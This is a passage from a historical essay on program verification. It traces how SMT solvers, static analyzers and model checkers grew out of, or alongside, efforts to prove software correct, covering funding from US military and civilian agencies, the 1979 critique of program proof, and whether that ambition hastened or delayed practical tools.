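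Some evidence suggests that a more modest aim would have been enough. Nelson and Oppen's first example is about making a program faster. If a loop counts from 0 to n, a compiler may be able to speed it up by making it count down from n to 0, but the compiler first has to prove that the order makes no difference. Oppen wrote in 1980 that optimizers, testing tools and debuggers all needed theorem proving, as verifiers did.

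Nelson went further in his doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Program Verification* (1981), where he wrote that "bug-catcher" was a better name than "verifier" for the kind of system he had in mind. He suggested that a successful run should end with the message "Sorry, can't find any more errors". He thought research had revealed formidable obstacles to fully reliable programs, but that a prover could be useful right away by establishing simpler facts. For instance, if it proved that an array index was always within bounds, a compiler could safely omit the runtime check.

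But Nelson wrote this after a decade of research on full proof, and the Pascal Verifier had given him a reason to build a prover and formulas to try it on. Compiler builders could have used such a prover too, but the pioneers named in later surveys were all working on verification. Nelson's modest goals show that someone could have built the solver for other reasons, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would have done so in the 1970s.

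### From Simplify to Z3

In the foreword to the textbook *Decision Procedures* (Kroening and Strichman, 2016), the computer scientist Randal Bryant describes a flurry of activity in the 1970s, mostly at Stanford and SRI, motivated by software verification and AI. He writes that this work "laid foundations that are still in use today". Activity fell off through the 1980s and 1990s, and people came to believe that computer systems, especially software, were too complex for formal reasoning. The notable exception was hardware verification, which began to succeed in the early 1990s with SAT solvers and binary decision diagrams, a compact way of representing true-or-false functions. Improved SAT solvers then helped revive interest in reasoning about numbers and other data.

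Bryant is a credible source on what solvers owe to software verification, because his own best-known contribution was to hardware verification. He published the main algorithms for binary decision diagrams in 1986.

Some work continued through the quiet years, when Nelson, David Detlefs and James Saxe wrote Simplify, the theorem prover behind the Extended Static Checker. Simplify used the Nelson–Oppen method to combine its solvers (Detlefs, Nelson and Saxe, *Simplify*, 2005). It also had a matching technique for handling statements about all values of a variable. Its weak point was its backtracking search, which kept rediscovering the same contradictions and was far slower than the new SAT solvers.

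Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues (2008), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, date modern SMT research to the late 1990s, when several groups independently tried to exploit the progress in SAT. An example from De Moura and Bjørner's 2011 article of the same name shows how the usual design works:

    not (a ≥ 3) and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)

The SAT solver treats "a ≥ 3" as a variable p and "a ≥ 5" as a variable q, without using their arithmetic meaning. It finds that p = false and q = true satisfies the formula. The arithmetic solver rejects this assignment, since a number that is at least 5 is also at least 3, and adds the clause "p or not q". The SAT solver then finds no satisfying assignment, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In a larger problem, the added clause would rule out the same combination in millions of other cases.

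Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner built Microsoft's SMT solver, Z3, which they described in 2008. Z3 draws heavily on the earlier verification work, including the Nelson–Oppen approach to combining solvers. De Moura had worked at SRI before joining Microsoft.

Many of Z3's uses have little to do with full proof. De Moura wrote in his foreword to Kroening and Strichman's textbook that security testing at Microsoft had used more than 500 machine-years of solving and uncovered hundreds of subtle security bugs. The testing tool runs a program, records the condition at each branch, and uses the solver to find an input that would make the program take a different branch. If a program crashes only when 3x + 1 = 3004, random testing is unlikely to try x = 1001, but a solver finds it immediately.

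Microsoft also connected Z3 to PREfix, the unsound bug finder, and found several overflow errors. De Moura and Bjørner illustrate this kind of error with binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle. To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest positions and divides by two. If both positions are 2³⁰, the sum is 2³¹, which is one too large for a 32-bit integer. The computer treats it as −2³¹, so the program tries to read a negative position in the array. An analyzer that treats integers as unlimited would miss this error, but Z3 can model 32-bit arithmetic exactly.

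### Would SMT solvers exist without the 1970s work?

The verification projects were clearly a source of SMT solvers, but several parts came from elsewhere. For arithmetic, Nelson and Oppen used the simplex method, which comes from operations research. McCarthy had proposed the basic rules for arrays in 1962, before Floyd's paper. Peter Downey, Ravi Sethi and Robert Tarjan published a method for reasoning about equalities in 1980, in a paper on "common subexpressions", the problem of how a compiler can avoid calculating the same thing twice. Their work was not fully independent of Nelson's, however, because Tarjan was his thesis advisor.

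Better SAT solvers also made it possible to do without the Nelson–Oppen method. A 32-bit number can be represented as 32 true-or-false variables, and chip designers already knew how to describe addition as a circuit. One can therefore translate a whole problem about numbers into one formula and give it to a SAT solver, though the formula can become enormous. In 2008, Barrett and colleagues counted this among the two most successful approaches. By 2016 the other approach, in which a SAT solver works with separate solvers for each kind of data, had become so dominant that Kroening and Strichman moved most of the translation methods to a late chapter.

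Chip designers had their own reasons to want something better than translation. Bryant explains that describing every bit of a system produced far too many states. For many purposes, engineers could instead treat a complicated multiplier as an unknown function f that always gives the same output for the same inputs. This would have given them formulas that mixed numbers with unknown functions, which the Nelson–Oppen method handles.

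Work from the 1970s suggests that chip designers wouldn't have needed very long to reinvent Nelson and Oppen's general method. Before 1979, researchers had already published separate solutions for arithmetic with arrays, arithmetic with unknown functions, and arrays with constant positions. The general method followed within a few years. But all these researchers were interested in similar problems, and a smaller group of chip designers might have been slower.

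Software verification also mattered later, as an application of SMT solvers. Fichte and colleagues write that many of the SMT problems from crucial applications come from software verification. Without the earlier projects, fewer people would have been trying to use these solvers on software around 2000, and there would have been less pressure to improve them.

The best guess is that the ambition to verify software brought practical SMT solvers forward by about five years, though anything from one year to twelve is plausible. This estimate is much shorter than the interval between Nelson and Oppen's paper and Z3 because solvers of the 1970s were too weak for most of the uses that make SMT valuable today. A five-year delay would have lost only part of the benefit, because engineers could still have translated many problems for a SAT solver, especially problems about chips and short runs of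 programs, where a fixed number of bits is enough.

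## Who paid for the research, and what they were promised

The verification projects that led to SMT solvers needed funding, as did the research behind the other byproducts. Whether these byproducts would have emerged without the hope of fully correct software depends on whether anyone would have paid for similar work without that hope.

### Funders and their stated purposes

Researchers often name a funder but seldom explain what the funder wanted. Blank cells in the table below mark information missing from the source. The entries on US security research come from *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history by MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997). The table also includes *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's famous attack on program proof, first published in 1977.

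| Work | Who paid | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and LaPadula's model of computer security, 1972–76 | US Air Force | A precise definition of security for shared computers |
| Program verification at SRI, 1970s | US agencies responsible for secure computing | Secure computer systems |
| The Cousots' early static analysis, 1975–76 | IRIA, a French state research institute | |
| The attack by DeMillo and colleagues, 1977 | US Army Research Office and National Science Foundation | |
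| Milner's paper on type inference, 1978 | | |
| Extended Static Checker, 1990s | Digital Equipment Corporation, the team's employer | Finding errors without proving full correctness |
| Astrée, from 2001 | French research bodies CNRS and École Normale Supérieure, later INRIA | Proving that C programs have no run-time errors |

Milner's acknowledgments named no funder. Even where the funding record is complete, a grant is weak evidence of what anyone believed. The Army helped pay for a paper arguing that program proof would fail, and the NSA funded Davis and Putnam only on condition that they drop first-order logic.

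The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for most theoretical computer science in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). By 1980 it had supported nearly 400 projects on the theory of computation. Thomas Keenan, who worked at the NSF, recalled that computer science had got its name "without much science in it". His colleagues decided that a science had to have theory, and encouraged applicants of all kinds to include some.

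This motive has nothing to do with correct software. The NSF would probably have funded some research on logic and the meaning of programs even if nobody had expected to prove ordinary programs correct, though it might have funded less, since the hope of proof gave applicants a practical justification. The theory was cheap, often needing only one researcher, so it could proceed without a funder who had a grand plan. Large verification projects needed such a funder, and many of those in the United States depended on the military.

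### What the US military wanted from proof

Military interest began with time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the NSA told a computing conference that a secure system had to treat users' programs as hostile. Five years later, an Air Force panel estimated that the service was losing $100 million a year because people with different security clearances could not safely share a machine. "Tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to break into existing systems. The panel proposed an $8 million research program.

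Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the panel's report, thought it was hopeless to keep patching holes. A tiger team might fail to break into a system only because it lacked imagination. He wanted a small "security kernel" that would check every request for data, and a mathematical model of what the kernel should allow. A proof that the kernel followed the model would cover attacks nobody had thought of.

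The model that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the Air Force had two main rules. "No read up" means that someone with a secret clearance can't read a top-secret file. "No write down" means that a program reading a top-secret file can't write to an unclassified one. If an enemy has secretly altered a text editor and a general uses it to open a top-secret file, the editor has the general's permission to read the file and could copy the contents somewhere less protected. The second rule prevents this even if nobody suspects the editor.

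In practice, two rules were not enough. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a way around them that uses an unclassified file readable by both a top-secret program and an uncleared one. The system blocks the uncleared program from writing to the file while the top-secret program is reading it. The top-secret program can therefore send a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the uncleared program receives the message by trying to write. Designers found that they could slow such "covert channels" but not remove them all.

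The military asked for much less than full functional correctness, since a kernel that refused every request would satisfy both rules and still be useless. The demand also came from time-sharing and espionage, so it would have existed even if Floyd and Hoare had never written about proof.

Without the hope of program proof, the same money might not have reached the same researchers. In 1976 two teams competed to build a secure network called Autodin II for the Defense Department. One proposed adding encryption to an existing kind of network, and the other proposed a formally verified kernel. The second team won, but its system ran two and a half years late, and in 1982 the department cancelled it and went back to encryption. If program proof had not seemed possible, the department would probably have chosen encryption from the start, and nobody needs to build a logic solver for that.

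Funding matters most for SMT solvers. Security agencies supported SRI's verification group through the 1970s, and Shostak was at SRI when he developed his method for combining solvers. So grand verification ambitions probably helped fund SMT solvers, at least indirectly. Without that money, chip designers would have had to find the same method later, with their own budgets.

### How the demand for proof shrank

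SRI's largest project of this kind, the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), began in 1973 and produced a 400-page specification. By 1980 its developers were suggesting that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because most of the proof was unfinished. A team at the University of California at Los Angeles verified 35–40% of a kernel and never finished the rest.

One early project that did succeed, the Encrypted Packet Interface, had a little over 4,000 lines of code. Its specialists verified between two and six lines per working day. At that rate, verifying a kernel of 10,000 lines, about the size of one that Honeywell built, would take between 7 and 20 person-years. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills.

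The Defense Department gave up on proving code. Its 1985 security standard, the Orange Book, required a proof only for the highest rating, A1, and the proof had to show only that the system's design agreed with a model of security, so programmers could still make mistakes when they turned the design into code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built the theorem prover used in SRI's early work, called this approach a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI defended it. He thought that proving code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that finding flaws in the design brought the quickest benefit. His position resembles Nelson's preference for a "bug-catcher" over a verifier.

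Few customers wanted even the reduced version. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of its A1 systems, and its marketing staff estimated that the A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the rating below. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a kernel for its VAX computers and tested it successfully with outside users, but cancelled it because the expected sales didn't justify the cost. Export controls had reduced those expected sales further.

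### Whether the 1979 attack reduced funding

Computer scientists sometimes give a different explanation for the decline. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had a large effect on program verification, reducing its funding and discouraging students from entering the field.

DeMillo and colleagues had argued that verification was "bound to fail" in its main purpose of increasing confidence in software. They wrote that mathematicians believe a theorem after other people have read the proof, explained it in their own words, generalized it and used it elsewhere, not just because each step follows from the one before. In one of their examples, an American group and a Japanese group published contradictory results in topology. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider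 only after a third group had supported the Americans.

Nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long, dull and useful only once. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns a few hours later to find the word "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof. In the 1979 journal version, they added that real programs keep changing and are hard to specify, and that language designers should not make ease of verification their main concern.

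The argument is weaker now that a small, well-tested program can check a long proof, since people need to trust only the checker. Years of automated testing found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, which is good evidence that proof can justify confidence. But somebody still has to read the specification. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admitted to mixed feelings about the paper but asked again, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

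The timing does not fit the claim that the paper caused the decline in military funding. The sharpest cut that MacKenzie and Pottinger report came in 1976, a year before the conference version. The Air Force suddenly stopped paying for Schell's program, perhaps because his superiors thought the whole Defense Department should solve the problem. Funding then recovered. Stephen Walker started a new computer security program at the department in 1978, and in 1980, a year after the journal version, he wrote that he had made developing verification technology his top priority. The slow progress of the projects is a simpler explanation for the later retreat from proving code. *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, a Times Higher Education review of MacKenzie's book on the subject, also attributes the fall in demand for verified systems to delays and costs.

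Civilian funding is harder to judge. The National Research Council calculates that the NSF's spending on theory rose by 13% after inflation between 1973 and 1996, from $6.1 million to $6.9 million in 1996 dollars. Theory's share of the NSF's computing budget fell from 20% to 7% over the same period, but the total budget was growing quickly, so the smaller share need not be an effect of the attack. The theory budget also covered subjects such as cryptography and computational complexity, so verification could have lost money within it. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reports that support for all computer science from four federal sources rose almost tenfold from 1976, to more than $500 million. A general shortage of money is therefore an unlikely cause, but the total doesn't show how much went to verification.

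There is some direct evidence that the paper changed minds. Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a Philadelphia company, wrote in a letter to the editor that it had explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. He called it the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since joining its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, in 1973. He seems to have been an unlikely customer for proof anyway.

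The claim about students rests on memory. In *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, the historian Haigh remarks that most of the field's history is still "locked up in the heads of participants". A count of verification grants and doctoral theses for each year from about 1974 to 1985 would be much better evidence. Until somebody produces one, the fairest conclusion is that the attack probably had little effect on military funding and may have discouraged some academics.

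### The verifying compiler

In 2003 Hoare proposed in *The Verifying Compiler* that researchers around the world build a compiler that checks a program's correctness before running it. He described this as an old challenge that the field had abandoned in the 1970s. A "grand challenge" of this type might take a thousand person-years over ten years or more.

Hoare judged his proposal by seventeen criteria. One was that the work should bring some benefit "even if the project as a whole fails". Another was that commercial development of existing products would probably not reach the goal. He thought "fashionable slogans" and the politics of standards drove the design of programming tools in industry. Companies also had to stay compatible with old code, and their customers didn't understand the science.

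A project that meets both criteria is useful even when it fails and does work that companies wouldn't have done, so its byproducts are a real gain. But Hoare gave little evidence that the project would be useful if it failed. Under the heading "Useful", he cited an estimate that unreliable software cost the United States $60 billion a year, and looked forward to commercial programs with an 80% chance of needing no correction in their first ten years. Most of these benefits would require a working verifying compiler.

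The criterion is also very easy to meet, since most large research programs produce something useful. Hoare himself wrote that researchers formulate a grand challenge as a focus for work "that they wish to pursue in any case". If so, the challenge might help them coordinate, but much of the research would have happened without it.

As reasons for thinking the goal had become feasible, he cited "spectacular" progress in SAT solving, which had come mainly from chip design, and program analyses that others had developed for optimizing compilers. Some of the tools that verifiers now use therefore came from engineers who wanted them for other purposes, and progress on those tools revived the ambition to prove programs correct.

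### The deadline of 2020

Two years later, in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (2005), Hoare noted that James King had proposed a program verifier in his 1969 thesis. He hoped that an international effort could meet the challenge within fifty years of that proposal, and wrote that "we only have fifteen years left to do it".

In *Verified software*, Hoare and Misra (2005) proposed a more cautious timetable. The main project would start in about five years, last fifteen, and take over a thousand person-years. It would deliver hundreds of verified programs totaling more than a million lines of code. They argued that software errors cost many times more each year than the whole project would. This is easily true. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, a thousand person-years would cost $200 million, or 1% of their lower estimate of the annual cost of avoidable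 errors in the United States. The project could pay for itself by preventing 1% of that damage for one year, but only if nothing else would have prevented it.

In 2003, Hoare proposed to judge success by whether a verifying compiler had become a standard part of some widely used set of programming tools. That had not happened by 2020. Huang and colleagues, who began their survey that December, found verification still outside the mainstream.

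On a more generous reading, part of the promise came true. The lowest of Hoare and Misra's several levels of verification was the absence of particular errors such as buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the memory reserved for some data. Static analyzers now check millions of lines of code for such errors. But work on one of these analyzers, Astrée, began before Hoare issued his challenge, so the challenge didn't prompt it. We also can't tell from a missed deadline whether the goal was too hard or the project never received the thousand person-years of work it needed. Hoare and Misra had foreseen the second problem, since some national agencies preferred shorter projects that would help their own industries.

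Interest has grown again because of AI. Programmers often don't fully understand the code that AI agents write for them, so they need some other assurance that it is correct. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) reports a sharp rise in web searches for formal verification over the past two years, and new learners for the proof language Lean, though neither shows that more software is being verified. If AI makes proof easy enough to become normal, Hoare's goal will be reached late and in a way that neither of his timetables included.

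### Failed predictions as a way to raise money

In his 1996 lecture on software reliability, Hoare wrote that the history of science and engineering is full of false predictions and broken promises, which seem to be an essential spur to knowledge. He added that nowadays they were "needed just to maintain a declining flow of funds for research". His example was President Nixon's campaign to cure cancer within ten years, which he said failed totally but contributed to the understanding behind molecular medicine.

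He was partly describing how funding works, and he may well have been right, since an applicant who promises a modest improvement can lose to one who promises a revolution. John McCarthy's draft of a grant request at Stanford University (1978) combined a principle for all software with a modest project. He called it "disgraceful" that programmers debug their programs instead of proving them correct, and then asked for money to build a proof-checker for students learning Lisp.

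One objection is that this argument excuses overpromising. If failed promises are acceptable because something useful usually turns up, no failure can count against a researcher. Funders can no longer compare proposals, because the most exaggerated one looks best, and they may overreact when they discover the exaggeration. The cancer example doesn't show that the ambitious promise was necessary, since biologists might have learned as much from the same money without a ten-year deadline.

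Researchers could also be candid and still get funded. A 1975 text from the Stanford AI Laboratory said that its work on proofs concentrated on Pascal and that there were no plans to apply it to the languages most industrial programmers used. Hoare and Misra called failure "an ever-present risk". In essays on the software for a proposed US missile defense, Parnas (1985) argued that program verification could not make such a system reliable, and that military funding of software research was inefficient and ineffective.

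The objection seems stronger than the defense. Researchers could reasonably cite Hoare's criterion of usefulness despite failure to a funder if they named the expected byproducts in advance and explained why nobody else would produce them. An unexpected byproduct, even a valuable one, does not make the original promise honest.

### Europe as a comparison

If European governments kept paying for work on full proof after American interest had fallen, the two regions might form a natural experiment. Useful tools should then have appeared sooner in Europe if pursuing full proof helped, and sooner in the United States if it got in the way.

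Europe and the United States differed somewhat. MacKenzie and Pottinger wrote in 1997 that the lead in applying formal verification was passing from security to safety-critical systems, where Europe was far more important. British universities also taught formal methods as ordinary practice. Haigh studied at Manchester from 1991, where the first programming course included VDM, a notation for writing precise specifications. He then moved to the United States for his doctorate and developed databases and web applications on the side, work in which "there wasn't much call for VDM".

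The byproducts roughly fit the pattern. ML and Astrée came from Europe, and their makers had close ties to research on proof, while Coverity and Chaff came from the United States and drew more on engineering. By 2010 the idea was familiar enough for Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computing research center, to hold a workshop called "Formal Methods – Just a Euro-Science?"

But the comparison can't show how many years the ambition gained. Cousot told that workshop that Americans had welcomed abstract interpretation immediately, with invitations from IBM in 1977, although most of the early followers were European. Ideas crossed the Atlantic within months, so each region benefited from research the other had paid for. The Extended Static Checker and the Nelson–Oppen method also came from American verification research, which never stopped. More recently, the US defense research agency DARPA funded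 HACMS, a program that used formal methods to protect a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter from hackers. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that such systems could be significantly more secure than the current norm.

Demand differed too. Europe had Airbus, which needed to show that its flight software was safe, while the United States had most of the large chip and software companies. Each region might have produced much the same tools as it did even if research funding had been the same in both.

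The Air Force's sudden funding cut in 1976 comes closer to an experiment, because it may have had more to do with military bureaucracy than with the quality of the research. SRI continued with its operating system until 1980, the Los Angeles team spent the late 1970s on its kernel, and new Defense Department money arrived in 1978, so the researchers evidently did not depend on one office. But all the identifiable replacement money came from people who also wanted proof, so the episode can't show what would have happened if no funder had wanted it.

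## Whether the pursuit of full proof delayed practical tools

The funders who wanted proof also paid for years of work that produced no usable tools. If the same researchers had spent those years on more modest goals, some of the byproducts might have arrived sooner. Much of the evidence for such a delay comes from people who worked on proof themselves.

### The case for delay

Hoare is a good example of the talent that went into long-term research on program proof. He worked in the computer industry from 1960 to 1968 and led the team that built an early compiler for Algol 60. He then moved to a university and spent three decades on program proof, expecting the research to occupy his whole working life and to reach industry only after he retired. In his 2009 retrospective, he wrote that both expectations had come true by 1999.

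Proof also takes a lot of labor. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* cites IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about five lines per working day. He contrasts this with Cleanroom, a method that relies on thorough documentation and code review. Teams that use it properly get fewer than one bug per 1,000 lines without proving anything.

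Wayne also complains that "most languages are designed for either full verification or no verification". A programmer who wants to prove only that a function never writes outside an array often has to use a language that makes this difficult. Wayne suggests that Rust and Haskell may be usable because experts in programming languages designed them, not experts in formal methods.

Early work on proof may also have damaged the reputation of more practical tools. *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream* (Rushby, 2007) reports that early researchers concentrated on proving small programs by hand and on specification languages, which did not appeal to working programmers. Universities taught the methods anyway, and some regulators required them. Many people concluded that formal methods were to be used "only if insisted upon by a professor or regulator". An engineer who believed this would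 have been slow to try even a useful tool.

Parnas (2010), in *Really Rethinking 'Formal Methods'*, called on researchers to question the assumptions behind their methods to understand why so few people had adopted them. If industry routinely used formal methods, he argued, nobody would write papers about individual successes. AdaCore's *Did SPARK 2014 Rethink Formal Methods?* (2016) reports that he listed 17 areas that needed rethinking, and that his article influenced the design of SPARK 2014, a language for writing verifiable programs. This suggests that some of the obstacles to adoption came from researchers' own choices. But the low adoption Parnas was trying to explain does not show that formal methods delayed other tools.

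### Proof against testing

In 1969 Hoare presented proof as a way to avoid the cost of testing. Forty years later he called this his "basic mistake", because proof and testing are both ways of gathering evidence that a program works. He had expected testing to become less effective as programs grew, and hadn't realized that tests "test the programmer, not the program". Rigorous testing drives careless programmers out of the profession, and a count of failed tests helps the others resist managers who want to release a program too early.

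When Hoare joined Microsoft after retiring from his university, he was surprised to find programmers using assertions to catch errors. The computer evaluated the assertions during overnight tests, and the programmers removed the slower ones before delivery.

His own division program, for example, has the loop invariant x = r + y·q. Suppose a programmer types "q := 2 + q" instead of "q := 1 + q" and runs the program with x = 17 and y = 5. After one pass, r is 12 and q is 2, so r + y·q is 22 instead of 17. If the program checks the invariant on every pass, it stops there, at the faulty line. Without the check, it finishes and outputs 6 remainder 2 for 17 divided by 5.

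Testing a program with assertions needs no theorem prover, and a computer of 1969 could have done it. If Hoare and his colleagues had promoted this use from the beginning, more programmers might have used assertions sooner. But Microsoft's programmers had taken up assertions without Hoare noticing, so academic opinion was probably not holding them back much.

### The dispute over unsound tools

An unsound tool can miss bugs it checks for, so a clean report doesn't prove that they are absent. The makers of the Extended Static Checker and Coverity accepted this limitation because they wanted to find bugs with little effort.

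Rushby thinks a debugging tool can miss some errors if this keeps false alarms low, but a tool used for certification should catch every error of a given kind, even if it raises more false alarms. Coverity found about 7,600 bugs in 17.5 million lines of open-source code, an average of 0.434 per 1,000 lines. The SPARK Examiner, a sound analyzer, found errors in aircraft software that had already passed the tests for the highest level of US certification.

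Hoare made a good argument for soundness in his 2009 retrospective. Hackers look for flaws that no reasonable set of tests would reach, for instance by disturbing the timing of two tasks running at once. If a tool finds 90% of such flaws, an attacker can still use the other 10%. Hoare also thought that proof, where possible, took less work than sorting through many false alarms.

Low regard for unsound tools could have delayed them by keeping verification researchers from working on bug finding. It is less likely to have affected the people who built the early bug finders, such as Johnson and Engler, who did not have a background in program proof. There is better evidence that verification researchers neglected another modest tool, the model checker.

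### Checking protocols at IBM and Bell Labs

Model checking, which explores every state a system can reach, has two main origins, one of which has little to do with program proof.

In the 1970s, Colin West and Pitro Zafiropulo of IBM's Zurich laboratory used a program to check communication protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages. Designers of protocols easily overlook what happens when messages cross. *Automated Validation of a Communications Protocol* describes their check of X.21, an international standard for connecting equipment to a public data network. The program derived 153 possible sequences of events for each side, which gave 23,409 pairs to test. It found several points where the standard did not fully define what should happen.

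Zafiropulo, West and colleagues (1980), in *Towards Analyzing and Synthesizing Protocols*, describe a more general method, which builds up every reachable state one step at a time. One of their examples has two machines, here called A and B:

1. At the start, both machines are in their initial state and no messages are on the way.
2. A can send message 1, or B can send message 3. The program records both possibilities.
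3. From either of these states, the other machine may send its own message before it receives anything, so the two messages cross.
4. Each machine receives the other's message and ends up in a state where it can only wait for another one.

Both machines wait forever because no message is in transit and neither can send one. The program detects this deadlock by finding a state with no messages in transit and no possible next step.

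The IBM group looked only for a few faults of this type and did not check whether the exchange achieved anything useful. They admitted that "we test for little" compared with people who prove assertions, but found their few tests very effective. The standards body for X.21 took up several of the faults they reported.

Other people built similar tools at about the same time. Holzmann (2018), in *Explicit-State Model Checking*, mentions a program that Jan Hajek used on textbook protocols in 1979. Holzmann's own tool, pan, followed at Bell Labs in 1980 and found its first real bug in telephone switching software on November 21 of that year. Pan later became the widely used model checker Spin. Both men wanted to find mistakes in protocols, and would very likely have built these tools even if nobody had hoped to make software fully correct.

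### Clarke and Emerson's dissatisfaction with manual proof

The other origin lies within program proof. Edmund Clarke finished his doctoral thesis on Hoare's logic in 1976. In a chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking*, he recalls that he was "quite skeptical" that proofs constructed by hand would work for larger programs. Allen Emerson, his doctoral student at Harvard, thought that proofs were so hard to construct that there had to be an easier way. He also objected that the method was one-sided, because when a proof attempt fails, the program may be wrong or the person may just not have been clever enough. Most programs contain errors, so a method that can't identify them has limited use.

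In 1981 Clarke and Emerson proposed having a computer check a system's states against a requirement written in temporal logic. Philosophers had developed this logic to reason about words such as "always" and "eventually", and in 1977 Amir Pnueli had suggested that programmers use it for systems that run indefinitely.

For example, suppose a telephone call goes from Dialing to Ringing, and from Ringing to either Ended or Stuck. A stuck call stays stuck. The requirement is that every call eventually ends. The checker starts with the set {Ended} and adds any state whose next states are all already in the set. It can't add Ringing, because Ringing may lead to Stuck. It can't add Dialing either, because Dialing leads to Ringing, so the requirement fails. A good checker also prints a counterexample, which here is Dialing, Ringing, and then Stuck forever.

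If an engineer adds a timeout that moves a stuck call to Ended, the checker can add Stuck to the set, then Ringing, then Dialing. The requirement now holds for every call without anyone having to write a proof.

Clarke doubts that their first algorithm could have handled even 1,000 states. A version he programmed after moving to Carnegie Mellon in 1982 could handle up to 100,000 states, at about 100 per second. It found previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs.

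### Whether the ambition helped or delayed model checking

Clarke and Emerson improved on earlier efforts to prove programs correct, but they also took parts of their method from those efforts. The step-by-step calculation in the telephone example comes from theory that Clarke had studied for his thesis. Pnueli had intended temporal logic, another part, for proofs by hand. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis developed essentially the same method in France without knowing of Clarke and Emerson's work. But they cited Clarke's earlier papers on program proof, so their invention wasn't independent of those efforts either.

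Temporal logic made a practical difference. Gregor Bochmann, who published a protocol-checking method in 1978, told Clarke that protocol researchers could easily describe a deadlock but had trouble describing undesirable loops, in which the machines keep running without making progress. Holzmann added a few temporal properties to his system only in 1987 or 1988, inspired by one of Pnueli's papers.

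Without the ambition, tools that search for deadlocks would therefore have arrived at about the same time. Protocol designers already wanted tools that check richer requirements, so those might have arrived only about five years later, plausibly two to ten.

There is also evidence of delay. Clarke noticed while working on his thesis that his results implied a primitive model checker, but he dropped the idea because he thought it would be impractical. Pnueli's 1977 paper showed that a computer could in principle settle any question in his logic for a system with finitely many states, and Clarke asks whether Pnueli should get the credit for inventing model checking. But Pnueli continued to concentrate on proofs, and his procedure would have been extremely slow. Clarke also says that the verification community "largely ignored" the work on protocols.

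Model checking was not popular at first, either. In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis describe the early reaction as mostly "confusion and disinterest". They list Edsger Dijkstra's description of model checking as "an acceptable crutch" among the more favorable comments that came later.

If researchers had been less attached to manual proof, someone might have combined these ideas by about 1977, four years sooner. But those researchers would still have cared about proof. If nobody had, Clarke would not have written that thesis, and Pnueli would probably not have written that paper. Critics who say that the ambition caused delay are often comparing what happened with what more open-minded researchers could have done. That comparison supports a complaint about how researchers pursued proof, but it doesn't show that model checking would have come sooner without the ambition.

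### Faster computers and better algorithms

Rushby gives several reasons why formal methods became practical. Automation had improved steadily, and processors had become much faster. Engineers had also begun to design systems as diagrams that a computer could analyze before anyone wrote code. Only one of his reasons concerns attitude: toolmakers learned that results short of full functional correctness could be valuable.

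Rushby also writes that automated theorem proving developed slowly, partly because many researchers were not trying to make it fast. They were interested in teaching logic, reproducing mathematical proofs and modeling human thought, not in proving programs correct. He works at SRI, which has built theorem provers for decades, so he may be inclined to credit automation.

Hoare estimated in 2009 that tools for proof had improved a trillion-fold since 1969. He multiplied a thousand-fold gain in each of computer memory, speed, cost, and the efficiency of algorithms. He admitted that the estimate was very crude, but even speed and algorithms alone give a factor of a million.

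Holzmann gives better numbers in *Software Model Checking*. In 1980 he modeled an experimental telephone switch, but the best machines available could not check the model completely. By about 2000, the time required had fallen by a factor of 86,400, from seven days to seven seconds. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, as Holzmann assumes, hardware accounts for a factor of about 10,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of about eight. A change in researchers' attitudes would not have given them the computers of 2000 in 1985.

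Algorithms mattered much more for some other tools, including SAT solvers. In 1987 Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realized that a model checker could use binary decision diagrams to represent huge sets of states compactly. Emerson writes that such checkers routinely handle circuits with 10³⁰ to 10⁹⁰ states, far more than any computer could store one by one. The ideas might have come sooner if more people had worked on these problems. But many of the improvements came from chip design, where engineers could make progress even while verification researchers pursued full proof.

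### Hackers and the demand for verification

Weak demand may also have limited practical tools. Hoare recalls a general belief that a fatal accident, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade software managers to consider verification. He says this never happened. After the Ariane 5 failure, managers first responded by testing more. His claim is a little too strong, since the same failure also increased demand for sound analyzers.

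Hoare attributed the software industry's interest in verification to hackers, whose attacks occasionally shut down businesses around the world at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time. He called this "totally unpredicted and unpredictable". If he is right, a company selling a verification tool in 1985 would have found few customers outside specialized fields, however practical the tool.

### Tools that did not need to wait

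Hardware and demand together explain most of the wait for SMT solvers, precise analyzers such as Astrée, and model checkers that can handle realistic systems. A less ambitious research community would probably not have produced these tools much sooner.

The explanation is weaker for simple bug finders. Coverity took whole nights to check millions of lines, but programs were smaller in the 1980s, and computers then could have run something like its two-state interrupt checker on many of them. There was also some demand, because programmers already used lint. Yet about twenty years passed between lint and tools such as PREfix and Coverity. If a few of the people who spent the 1980s on program proof had studied the mistakes programmers make, such tools might have appeared up to five years sooner.

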